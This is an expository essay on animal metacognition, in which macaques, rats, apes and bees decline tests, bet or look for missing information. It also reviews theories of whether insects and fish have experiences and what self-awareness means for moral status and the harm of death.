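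Suppose an animal hears three kinds of tone. A right answer is worth 10 units, a wrong answer 0, and skipping 6. For each kind of tone the animal keeps an estimate, *V*, of what answering is worth, and after each answer it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward, *r*, that it has just received:

*V*(new) = *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*)

If *V* is 8, a right answer raises it to 8.2 and a wrong answer lowers it to 7.2. Over many trials, *V* settles near the average reward for that tone.

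| Tone | Chance of a right answer | Learned value of answering | Value of skipping | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 9.5 | 6 | Answers |
| Medium | 80% | 8.0 | 6 | Answers |
| Hard | 55% | 5.5 | 6 | Skips |

The animal skips the hard tones although it has no information about how sure it is. It also appears to know when it will succeed, because it is right more often on the trials it chooses to answer. If the three tones are equally common, it is right on about 88 per cent of those trials, compared with about 77 per cent when it has to answer every trial.

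Researchers can partly answer this objection by comparing chosen and compulsory tests of the same difficulty. An animal that has learned only a value for each tone should be equally accurate on a given tone whether or not it had a choice. But hearing is noisy, so the same tone does not always sound the same to an animal. If the animal instead learns values for its impressions of tones, it will skip tests when a tone seems close to the boundary, which is also when it would often be wrong. It will then be more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones, even for a single tone. This associative explanation is close to the metacognitive one it was meant to replace, because the animal is responding to an internal state that varies with its chance of being right.

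The rewards in the rat experiment do not show whether the rats monitored their own uncertainty or only learned associations. A rat that guesses between "short" and "long" gets three pellets on average, the same as it gets by skipping, so a rat that compared only averages would never have a reason to skip. The associative explanation therefore has to add that rats prefer a certain three pellets to an even chance of six, which is plausible for a hungry animal. But a rat that monitored its own uncertainty would need the same preference.

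### Designs that rule out simpler explanations

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review how researchers have tried to exclude learned rules as an explanation. One method is to switch the animal to new tasks and pictures, for which it cannot have learned separate values. Another is to delay rewards and penalties until the animal has completed several trials, so that it cannot easily connect an outcome with a particular stimulus.

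Neither method rules out response competition. An animal that has forgotten the answer is only weakly drawn to any of the four pictures, so it may press the skip button because no picture attracts it more. To exclude this explanation, researchers have the animal either decide whether to take the test before the answers appear, as Hampton's macaques did, or answer first and then bet on its answer.

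*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a betting experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace. Rhesus monkeys saw six pictures one after another, then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, but before learning whether they were right, they chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after errors.

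Having an animal decide before a test whether to take it doesn't by itself show that the animal is judging its own knowledge, if it has already encountered what makes the test hard. Foote and Crystal's rats chose after hearing the noise, so they could have learned to skip the test whenever the noise lasted about 4 seconds. Hampton's macaques could have used the length of the delay in the same way, but delay alone would not explain why they did better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones after the same delay, or why they declined the test when there had been no picture to remember.

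Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, directly compared the two times of judgement. Six rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test either during the delay or once the test was on the screen, except for the third of tests that were compulsory. In some tasks they had to keep the picture in mind, and in others they could rely on whether it looked familiar. The monkeys judged their memory accurately at both times in both kinds of task, and did best when they judged familiarity with the test in front of them. This makes sense because a picture has to be in view before it can look familiar. The result also suggests that monkeys use more than one source of information about their memory.

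There is also evidence that monkeys can monitor their memory for sequences. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a list of images and could then judge the order of two of them or decline the test. They were less accurate, and declined more often, when the two images had been close together in the list.

Researchers can also let an animal look for information it lacks. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes while the animal watches and sometimes behind a screen. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look into the tubes more often when they have not seen where the food went. According to Subias and colleagues, apes that could use sound to locate food also looked less when the experimenter shook the right tube and made the food rattle. When looking took more effort, apes made fewer unnecessary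 looks but still looked when they needed to. An animal that simply searched until it saw food should not have treated the two cases differently.

This behaviour does not require long laboratory training. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that free-ranging macaques were also more likely to look into tubes when they had not seen where the food was hidden. However, they sometimes checked when they already knew where it was, and only one individual adjusted its checking to both the effort involved and the value of the food, as apes do.

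| Animal | When it could skip, bet or look | Simpler explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | While the answers were available | Learned values for tones, or response competition |
| Rat | After the noise but before the test | Learned values for noises of middling length |
| Great apes | Before choosing a tube, or after answering | Response competition in most tubes tasks |
| Macaques | Before, during or after the test | Responding to a weak memory without representing it as one's own |
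| Honey bee | While the answers were available | Leaving as the default response |

Macaques have passed the widest range of controls. Apes have also judged their answers accurately after giving them. In 2017, Victoria Templer and two co-authors reported that rats transferred the habit of declining tests from one odour-memory task to another. Capuchins have passed at least one test with separate judgements, but Hampton (2019) describes them as doing much worse than rhesus monkeys.

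The case for bees is the weakest of the five in the table. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* found that bees need less evidence to reject a flower than to accept one, perhaps because landing exposes them to spiders and mantids. A bee that gathers too little evidence to land will therefore leave, which looks like opting out of a hard choice. Perry answers the associative objection in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*. He argues that a bee relying on association would still have to tell difficult trials from easy ones and give them different weights, and that nobody knows whether this is simpler for a brain than computing uncertainty. His reply is a fair reason not to treat association as the default explanation, but it doesn't show which process the bees used.

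### Signals of confidence in the brain

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and his colleagues looked for signs of confidence in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobe. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which odour was stronger. They then waited to find out whether they would get a reward.

Let *x* be the rat's impression of the percentage of odour A, which is the true percentage plus some random error. The rat chooses A if *x* is above 50. The further *x* is from 50, the more likely the choice is to be right, so a brain could calculate confidence in this task from that distance. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average distances are as follows.

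| True share of odour A | Right choices | Average distance from 50 when right | Average distance from 50 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 69% | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 84% | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 98% | 20.6 | 3.7 |

As the mixture gets easier to judge, confidence rises on right choices and falls on wrong ones. A rat chooses wrongly on the 70 per cent mixture only if it misjudges the mixture by more than 20 percentage points. It will rarely be off by much more than that, so when it chooses wrongly, its impression will usually lie just on the wrong side of the 50 per cent boundary.

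Kepecs and his colleagues found neurons whose firing followed this crossed pattern while the rats waited. A signal of difficulty alone would be the same for right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so these neurons carried information about the particular choice the rat had just made. When the rats could abandon the wait and start a new trial, they did so more often when the model predicted low confidence. But calculating confidence this way requires only an impression and a boundary, not any information about the rat as the one who made the choice.

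In macaques, damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can disrupt confidence in a memory while sparing the memory itself. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested seven intact monkeys, three with damage to the upper side of the prefrontal cortex and three with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. The monkeys touched a cross on a screen and later had to pick which of two crosses was in the original position. All three groups remembered the position about equally well. Intact monkeys were more often right when they answered quickly, so the researchers used speed as a substitute for confidence. In monkeys with damage to the upper prefrontal cortex, speed no longer predicted accuracy when the two crosses could be close together.

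This is indirect evidence, because a fast answer is not a report of confidence and each damaged group had only three animals. The same monkeys showed no deficit when the researchers varied the delay instead of the distance between the crosses. But other experiments summarised by Kwok and colleagues used bets to measure confidence and temporarily inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex. One area mattered for confidence in older memories, another for confidence in recent ones, and a third, at the very front, for recognising that an item was new. Confidence in memory evidently depends on processes partly separate from memory itself.

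Orbitofrontal damage in macaques did not disturb the link between speed and accuracy, which seems to conflict with the results in rats. Kwok and colleagues cite other evidence that damage to this region can affect confidence without affecting task performance. The difference may come from the measure or from the task, since the rats judged smells and the monkeys remembered positions.

Macaques can also estimate how well they will do on a task they have not yet attempted, according to Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, 2026). Four macaques chose between two patches of moving dots, then indicated whether the dots in the chosen patch were moving left or right. In the white patch, between 3 and 75 per cent of the dots moved together, and a right answer always earned a reward. In the blue patch,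 all the dots moved together, so the answer was obvious, but the probability of a reward varied between 0.1 and 0.9. The number of dots showed the monkey this probability. The value of the white patch therefore depended on the monkey's own performance, whereas the blue patch's value depended on luck. The researchers rotated the chosen patch by 90 degrees before the second stage, so the monkeys could not work out the answer in advance.

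All four monkeys chose the white patch more often when it was the better bet. They were also more accurate on white patches that they had preferred to a good blue option than on equally difficult white patches that they had preferred to a poor one. Assigning a fixed value to each level of difficulty would not produce this difference. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the monkeys assessed their own likely performance on each trial. Alternatively, some patches may have looked clearer because the monkey happened to be alert, which also helped it in the second stage. The monkey would then be relying on how the dots looked, which would still be a good predictor of its own success.

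Activity in area 45a, on the side of the frontal lobe, varied with the monkey's chance of answering correctly, while activity in a neighbouring area varied with the probability of reward for the blue patch. When the researchers disrupted area 45a with ultrasound in three monkeys, the monkeys' choices depended less on their chance of answering correctly, but they judged the movement of the dots as well as before. Monkeys used their chance of answering correctly less than people did, and one of the four used it reliably only when the white patches were fairly easy.

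### Brain areas active when people think about themselves

If a region of the human brain were active only when people thought about themselves, researchers could look for similar activity in animals. The usual candidates are the cortical midline structures, which are areas along the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures and the Self* (Musholt, 2013) reviews evidence that these areas respond to information about oneself across many tasks and senses. In a typical study, people in a scanner rate how well words for personality traits describe them.

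Several of these areas also respond to familiar people and places, and to judgements that have nothing to do with oneself. Similarly, the mouse neurons that responded both to a reflection and to another mouse of the same strain may not be specific to the self. One area near the front of the corpus callosum seemed more specific to the self in a meta-analysis by Qin and Northoff, but many of the original studies lacked the controls needed to be sure. Other regions, such as the left anterior insula, also help process information about oneself.

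Rating one's own personality requires a concept of oneself, so these studies tested only people who already had one. Activity in a macaque's midline areas while it looked at a familiar picture would not show that it was thinking about itself. Musholt also argues that having experiences is different from being aware of oneself as having them, and most of the imaging studies address only that awareness.

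### Confidence without a self

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that an animal can pass these tests without representing its own mind. An uncertain monkey may assess the risk of answering, or feel anxious, and choose the safe option. An ape that lacks information may feel curious and look into a tube. Neither animal needs to be aware that it is uncertain or ignorant. Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

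Carruthers holds that the monkey's anxiety is about the test. A person who thinks "I don't remember", however, represents herself and her memory. Subias and colleagues call this kind of thinking declarative metacognition, and contrast it with procedural metacognition, in which feelings of confidence or doubt guide behaviour without any concept of a mental state. Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) likewise describe a range, from learned cues through internal signals to explicit judgements about one's own memory.

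Subias and colleagues see support for procedural metacognition in cases where confidence does not match knowledge. Monkeys with prefrontal damage may remember something but behave as if they did not. Misleading cues can also make healthy monkeys overconfident or underconfident, as they do people. These results count against the idea that a monkey skips a test simply because its memory is weak, and show that a second process estimates how good the memory is. But errors in that estimate do not mean that the monkey represents itself, since a thermostat's sensor can also misread a room's temperature without the thermostat representing itself.

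An animal may also use its own behaviour as a cue. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that wavering produces bodily signals as well as visible movement, and that such behaviour contributes to people's reports of confidence. A chimpanzee might then decline a test because it feels itself hesitating. This would be a kind of metacognition, but the information would come through the animal's sense of its own body.

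Newen and Montemayor go further in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025), inferring that monkeys have a basic awareness of their own memory. They base this on monkeys declining memory tests, which they count, along with mirror self-recognition, as a nonverbal test of reflexive self-consciousness. They argue that researchers have ruled out a wide variety of outside cues. This supports the claim that the monkeys use an internal cue, but Carruthers can accept that claim, because anxiety is internal too.

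Chimpanzees come closer to examining their own beliefs. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Madagain and others in which chimpanzees chose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that lenses in the other windows made the rewards look larger or smaller. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees may have represented their first belief as possibly wrong, or they may have had two conflicting size estimates and looked for more information to settle the conflict.

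A better test would require the animal to attribute the same kind of state to itself and to others. A monkey could see whether a partner had seen the picture, then choose between taking a memory test itself and passing it to that partner. Suppose that, from the first trials, it kept the tests on pictures it remembered and passed on the others only to partners that had seen the picture. It would then be treating knowledge as something that either of them could have, which would meet Musholt's requirement that the animal contrast its own states with those of others. A signal that merely makes the monkey skip tests when its memory is poor would not explain its choice of partner.

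In the terms used here, a confidence signal is implicit self-related information. It concerns the animal's own memory or perception, but the animal could succeed in the experiments without representing whose memory or perception it is. Macaques use such signals flexibly, which makes them the best candidates for representing these states as their own.

### Remembering past events

An animal might also be aware of itself through memories of its own past. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested scrub jays, birds that hide food and recover it later. The jays stored peanuts and wax worms. They prefer the worms, but worms decay while peanuts keep. After 4 hours the jays searched mainly where they had stored worms. After 124 hours, jays that had learned that worms decay searched mainly for peanuts. So they remembered what they had stored, where, and something about how long ago.

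Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, adapted the experiment by having monkeys search for two kinds of food in a large room. The monkeys remembered which food was where but did not take into account how much time had passed. Monkeys can remember the order of images on a list, however, so they may have had difficulty with the long intervals or with this particular task.

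Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory episodic-like rather than episodic because human episodic memory also involves reliving an event as part of one's own past. A person may know the what, where and when of her own birth without remembering it. Likewise, a jay could have stored facts about its worms without being able to relive hiding them. It could even have used the faintness of its memory to judge how much time had passed. Similarly, recordings show that a rat's hippocampus can run through a route, but not whether the rat experiences the journey.

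The monkeys that declined tests of order were responding to how reliable their memory of a sequence was. This links metacognition to memory for events more closely than the jays' choices do. But a monkey could judge that its memory of which image came first is poor without remembering itself looking at either image.

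## Whether a self-model implies experience or moral status

A bee may feel nothing as it turns to fit through a slot. But some researchers argue that one kind of self-model, a unified model of a moving animal in its surroundings, is enough for phenomenal consciousness, which would mean that insects have experiences.

Moral status is a separate question. An animal has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think that any animal able to suffer has moral status, and some think that self-awareness gives an animal a further interest in staying alive.

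### Barron and Klein's argument

Barron and Klein published their argument in 2016. It has three premises:

1. The vertebrate midbrain combines information about what the animal senses, what its body needs and how it is moving into a single model of the animal in its surroundings.
2. This model gives vertebrates the capacity for experience.
3. The insect brain builds a model that does the same job.

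Klein and Barron conclude that insects have the capacity for experience. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), their reply to 19 commentaries, they explain that they mean the most basic kind of experience, which does not require an animal to reflect on itself. They think such experience is closely tied to having a first-person perspective, and a model centred on the animal's own body provides one. They draw on Merker's account of the midbrain and neighbouring structures beneath the cortex.

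Few critics deny that the midbrain combines information in this way, but Hill (2016), in *Insects*, points out that the cortex does too. For example, magnetic pulses applied to part of the parietal cortex can disrupt how people combine sight and touch. Finding a place where the brain combines the senses therefore does not show where experience arises.

### Is the midbrain enough?

People can remain conscious after losing large parts of the cortex, whereas damage beneath the cortex can leave them unconscious. Merker also relied on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) describes how Merker interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards objects, seemed to recognise people and responded emotionally to their siblings.

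Hill objects that the injuries show only that consciousness needs the midbrain, not that the midbrain is enough to produce it. The children's behaviour could show that it is enough, but Hill finds this behaviour too simple to be good evidence of experience. People with blindsight can also turn towards objects that they report not seeing, and the children's smiles and cries might express unconscious needs in a way that prompts parents to help. Birch adds that these children keep varying amounts of cortex, which could be responsible for whatever experience they have.

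Blindsight is also a problem for the theory, because patients with it lose conscious sight although their midbrain is intact. Klein and Barron answer that the midbrain provides the capacity to have experiences, while the cortex shapes what people experience. Damage to the visual cortex would then remove visual experiences without removing the capacity for experience. They could give the same answer to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, which points out that removing the superior colliculus, the visual part of the midbrain, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates.

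The answer is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If losing a particular kind of experience does not count against the theory, the decisive case would be a person with no working cortex, who could not describe any experience.

Studies of anaesthesia have the same weakness. Långsjö and colleagues scanned people as they regained consciousness and found activity mainly in deep brain structures. In *Is cortex unnecessary?*, Allen-Hermanson (2016) argues that Klein and Barron overestimate their evidence, partly because the cortex was also active in this study. Klein and Barron reply that the cortical activity was slight and mostly in the anterior cingulate cortex, where damage usually disturbs emotion rather than consciousness. But Långsjö's team judged that people were conscious when they opened their eyes on command, and Birch notes that unconscious people sometimes obey simple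 commands.

Newen and Montemayor cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, woke anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys reacted to pain and other stimuli, but could not do tasks that required focused attention. When the stimulation stopped, they lost consciousness again. This is good evidence that stimulating a structure beneath the cortex can restore consciousness, but the monkeys still had a cortex, so the stimulation may not have been enough on its own.

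Birch thinks that applying any theory of human consciousness to other animals poses a dilemma. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. The evidence for this theory comes from healthy adults who can say what they see, but no other animal has the full human set of systems, and the theory does not specify how many an animal could lack and still be conscious. A less demanding theory such as Merker's covers more animals, but the evidence for it has to come from people who cannot report their experiences.

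*Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) starts from the explicit assumption that certain brain structures are enough for experience. The paper compares this to the work of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, without knowing how chromosomes carried heredity. The comparison is reasonable for a research programme. But Morgan could test his assumption's predictions about inheritance by breeding flies, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a fly has experiences.

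Klein and Barron also argue that an animal that never had a cortex differs from one that has lost it. The cortex may have taken over work that structures beneath it did in earlier vertebrates, so a mammal could need a cortex for experience even if an insect does not. This weakens blindsight as evidence against insect experience, but it equally weakens the evidence from people in favor of it, since an insect brain is not a human brain with the cortex removed.

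### What the insect brain has in common with ours

Klein and Barron (2025) describe more exactly what the two kinds of brain share. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and decide when to go home. To compare these options, its brain must correct what it senses for the bee's own movement and relate the result to the bee's needs and to what it has learned. Klein and Barron call the process that does this a phenomenal interface. It estimates several values for each possible action, one for each need. For example, a visit to one flower might offer plenty of nectar and no pollen, with some danger from spiders.

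A phenomenal interface requires more than a corollary discharge. Klein and Barron think the roundworm *C. elegans* probably has no such interface, although it uses signals about its own movements to steer. The worm's hunger and other drives mostly work in parallel and inhibit one another, so the worm never brings them into a common framework. Room-cleaning robots probably don't have a phenomenal interface either. They move, locate themselves and map rooms, but they probably solve these problems differently.

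Klein and Barron use Schellenberg's distinction between "here" and "me" to describe the bee's perspective. On their account, the bee represents the world from "here" but does not have to represent itself as a self. Their theory therefore requires a self-model but not explicit self-representation, so failing to find explicit self-representation in experiments on bees does not count against it.

The claim that insects have such an interface depends on two parts of the brain working together. The central complex tracks direction, and the mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about smells and sights. Klein and Barron argue that signals from the mushroom bodies influence whether an insect turns towards an object or away from it. The biologist Shelley Adamo finds little evidence of a network that joins the two regions, which process harmful stimuli largely in parallel. In people, pain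 involves a network that joins sensation with memory, emotion and self-awareness. Both views may be right, because a connection that steers an insect away from a bad smell need not be a pain network.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* proposes instead that a brain experiences a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this awareness comes from layers of circuits that predict the processing. The fruit fly's pathways for harmful stimuli lack the necessary connections, so the paper concludes that flies, and insects with similar brains, do not feel pain.

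The neuroscientist Brian Key had made a similar objection in 2016, arguing that a conscious brain needs networks that observe its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron replied that if such observation means only summarising sensory signals or feeding them back, insects do it. They added that an inner observer would be no easier to explain than the brain itself. The later account avoids part of this reply because it specifies the circuits. But it bases its requirements for experience on the human cortex, and insects might produce experience in another way.

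Critics also question attributing experience to insects if simpler processes can explain their behaviour. They cite the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. Klein and Barron reply that this objection assumes experience is a higher process. If experience is ancient and widespread, the rule gives no reason to deny it to insects. They are right about the rule, but an argument for insect experience still needs its own evidence.

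In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) look for this evidence in many kinds of behaviour rather than in one brain mechanism. Bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew faster to a colour that might or might not signal food, as if they had become more optimistic. Bumblebees also rolled small balls repeatedly without any reward. When researchers tied down an ant and partly buried it, nestmates removed the sand above its hidden body parts and bit hard at the thread, but pulled only gently on its legs. Chittka and colleagues conclude that conscious experience in insects is at least plausible, though no single finding proves it.

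Some of this evidence concerns self-models and some concerns feelings, and evidence of one does not establish the other. The rescuing ants must tell legs from thread and, when several ants are working, their own legs from those of others. They could do so by touch and smell without feeling concern. A response that looks emotional can also occur without most of the nervous system. After unavoidable shocks, many animals stop trying to escape even when they can, and Chittka and colleagues note that researchers have produced the same change in decapitated cockroaches.

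Chittka and colleagues consider the objection that a robot could be programmed to do all this, and reply that evolution is unlikely to produce creatures that merely pretend to be conscious. They also argue that if insects can learn, attend and avoid danger without consciousness, it becomes unclear what consciousness does for people. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks consciousness evolved for these purposes. A critic can accept it and conclude that human consciousness does something else, such as supporting speech or long-term planning, or that it has no separate function.

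Birch proposes a test that does not depend on a complete theory of consciousness. If a picture appears very briefly and another immediately follows, people may not consciously see the first, although their brains still process it. Birch hypothesizes that conscious perception facilitates a group of abilities, so researchers should look for abilities in insects that appear together when a stimulus is visible and disappear together when a second stimulus masks it. This pattern would be better evidence of experience than another impressive ability, because a robot built to perform each task separately would not be expected to lose all the abilities at once. The evidence would still be indirect, since the link between these abilities and experience comes from people.

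### Theories that give the self-model another role

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people feel they are selves because the brain builds a model of the whole person that the person cannot recognise as a model. Someone looking through a clean window similarly does not notice the glass. An animal that cannot reflect on its own mind would easily meet the condition of not recognising its model as a model. It is harder to show that a bee has one model of its whole body, because its estimates of size and direction may serve separate tasks. Metzinger does not think all experience requires a self-model, since he allows that a person can lose the sense of self and remain conscious.

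The American neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the model that matters for awareness is the brain's model of its own attention. In his account, the brain selects some signals over others and keeps a simplified description of this process, which helps control it. The description leaves out the neurons and represents attention as an awareness of things, which is why people say they are aware. A bee that attends to blue flowers would not count as aware on that basis alone, because it would also need a model of its own attention.

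The most demanding higher-order theories hold that experience requires thoughts about one's own mental states, which would exclude most animals. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes a less demanding version, in which a mechanism judges whether activity in sensory areas comes from the world or is noise. Newen and Montemayor object that the brain can treat a signal as a reliable guide to action without experience, as in blindsight. They think a mechanism that did more than this would be a form of attention or self-monitoring. The rats that gave up waiting when they were likely to be wrong may have something like Lau's mechanism, but being confident in a choice differs from judging that a smell is real.

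Phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience, explain the self through experience rather than experience through the self. The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi argues that every experience is present to someone from the inside, so any creature with experiences has a minimal self. Because this self is a feature of experience and not a model that produces it, the view gives no way to find out whether a bee has experiences.

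People who take psychedelic drugs sometimes report that their sense of self disappears, and critics use these reports against theories that tie experience to selfhood. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, responds by distinguishing the familiar sense of self from a deeper process in which the brain estimates how well its actions can keep it in the states it needs. On his account, experience requires the deeper process, which can continue when the familiar self disappears. A phenomenologist could answer that the drug removes the person's story about herself but not the fact that the experience is hers. Researchers cannot use the reports to choose between these answers, because people give them from memory, after their sense of self has returned.

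Newen and Montemayor place reflexive self-consciousness, their name for awareness of one's own mental states, last in a sequence of three. Basic arousal, which includes pain and other simple feelings, alerts the body to danger. General alertness lets an animal focus on one thing at a time and learn in more complex ways. Reflexive self-consciousness lets it plan for the long term by taking its own mind and the minds of others into account. They argue that reflexive self-consciousness is general alertness directed at oneself and adds no new kind of experience, although their paper's title refers to three types of consciousness. Their main reasons are that this is the simplest explanation and that awareness of one's own mind and of other minds involves much of the same brain activity.

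On this account an animal can feel pain without being aware of itself as the one in pain, as DeGrazia supposes a newborn does. Higher-order theorists would have to deny this, or accept that the newborn represents her own pain in some simple way.

| Theory | Bee | Fish | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unified model of the moving animal is enough (Barron and Klein) | Has experiences | Has experiences | Has experiences |
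| The brain must predict its own sensory processing (Key) | Feels nothing | Probably feels nothing | Probably has experiences, because it has a cortex |
| The animal must represent its own mental states (higher-order theories) | Very unlikely to have experiences | Unlikely on most versions | Possible on the less demanding versions |
| The brain must model its own attention (Graziano) | No clear evidence of such a model | Perhaps a simple form of awareness | Probably aware |
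| The animal must have an integrated self-model to feel like a self (Metzinger) | Doubtful | Possible | Probable |
| All experience includes a minimal self (Zahavi) | A minimal self if it has experiences | A minimal self if it has experiences | A minimal self if it has experiences |
| Basic arousal comes before self-consciousness (Newen and Montemayor) | Left open | Basic arousal | Basic arousal and general alertness |

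Most of the entries are inferences from the theories, since few of these authors discuss all three animals. The theories differ most on the bee and the fish, even though all of them could be compatible with the same behavioral findings. A cleaner wrasse passing the mark test would matter a great deal to Newen and Montemayor, who count mirror self-recognition as a sign of reflexive self-consciousness. It would matter much less to Klein and Barron, whose theory implies that the fish was already conscious before the test.

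### Experience, suffering and moral status

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that any being able to feel pleasure or pain has interests that deserve equal consideration. DeGrazia also thinks this capacity, sentience, is enough for moral status. Neither requires an animal to recognise itself or think about its own mind, so on their views, failing the mirror test by ignoring a mark on its face does not lower a dog's moral status.

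Lamey (2016) points out that animal ethicists usually assume that experience and the capacity to suffer go together. But an animal could conceivably see colours without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant, and it is not obvious that such an animal could be wronged. So even if Barron and Klein are right that insects have experiences, a further argument is needed to show that insects can suffer. Klein and Barron think they can provide one. On their theory, the interface marks objects as attractive or aversive, and they regard pain as a basic bodily sensation, like hunger, that any conscious animal should have. But a brain can assign a low value to an action without the animal feeling pain, so this argument relies on the same assumption that links the interface to experience.

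Klein and Barron accept that conscious insects would have moral standing, and say that what people owe them depends on what they feel. An insect in pain would have a stronger claim than one that only felt slightly sleepy. They also suggest that people may have duties to insects collectively, such as a duty not to drive honey bees extinct with pesticides, even if it is hard to sympathise with any one bee.

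Self-awareness might affect how much an animal can suffer. A person can dread an operation for weeks, but an animal with no idea of the future cannot. Singer points out that understanding can also reduce suffering. Captors can tell a prisoner of war that they will not harm him and will release him when the war ends, but they cannot reassure a captured wild animal. Reflective self-awareness therefore does not make every pain worse, and an animal's lack of it is not a general reason to count its pain for less.

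### An interest in going on living

Singer gives self-awareness a larger role in the ethics of killing. He calls a being a "person" if it is aware of itself as a distinct individual with a past and a future. A person can want to finish a book or see her children grow up, and killing her frustrates those desires. An animal that is sentient but not self-aware has no such desires. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer argued that painlessly killing such an animal destroys the pleasure it would have had, but that creating another, equally happy animal could in principle make up for this loss.

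Singer gives the example of a fish that loses consciousness. It has no wishes about what will happen afterwards, and if it wakes, it is not aware of having existed before. He reasons that, from the fish's point of view, it makes no difference whether it wakes or another fish replaces it.

DeGrazia argues that an animal can have an interest in its future without thinking about it. He defends the deprivation account, on which death harms an animal by taking away the good life it would otherwise have had. Replacing a dog that died with a new one would not make up for that dog's loss. A dog has an interest in being vaccinated although it doesn't know what a vaccine is, and it could have an interest in living another year in the same way.

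DeGrazia still thinks that death usually harms a person more. To explain why, he turns to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that an individual's present interest in its future depends on how closely memories, intentions and lasting desires connect it to that future. In simplified form:

*interest in living* = *value of the life ahead* × *strength of the psychological connection*

Suppose a person and a rat each have a future worth 100 units, and the person's psychological connection to that future is 0.9 and the rat's is 0.3. McMahan would multiply the two, so their interests in continuing to live are 90 and 30. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure either quantity. On McMahan's view, the interest varies by degree and is above zero for any animal with some connection to a future worth living, whereas Singer holds that an animal either has desires about its own future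 or does not.

The two views therefore call for different evidence. Singer's requires signs that an animal is aware of itself over time, which the mark test does not measure. A wrasse that scrapes its throat may recognize itself in the mirror without expecting to be alive tomorrow. Singer counts great apes as persons, partly because apes trained in sign language have referred to themselves and to past events. On McMahan's view, ordinary memory and lasting goals matter even if the animal is unaware of having them. Cleaner wrasses have long-term memories, so a fish that wakes after losing consciousness keeps some connection with its earlier life, even if Singer is right that it never thinks of that life as its own.
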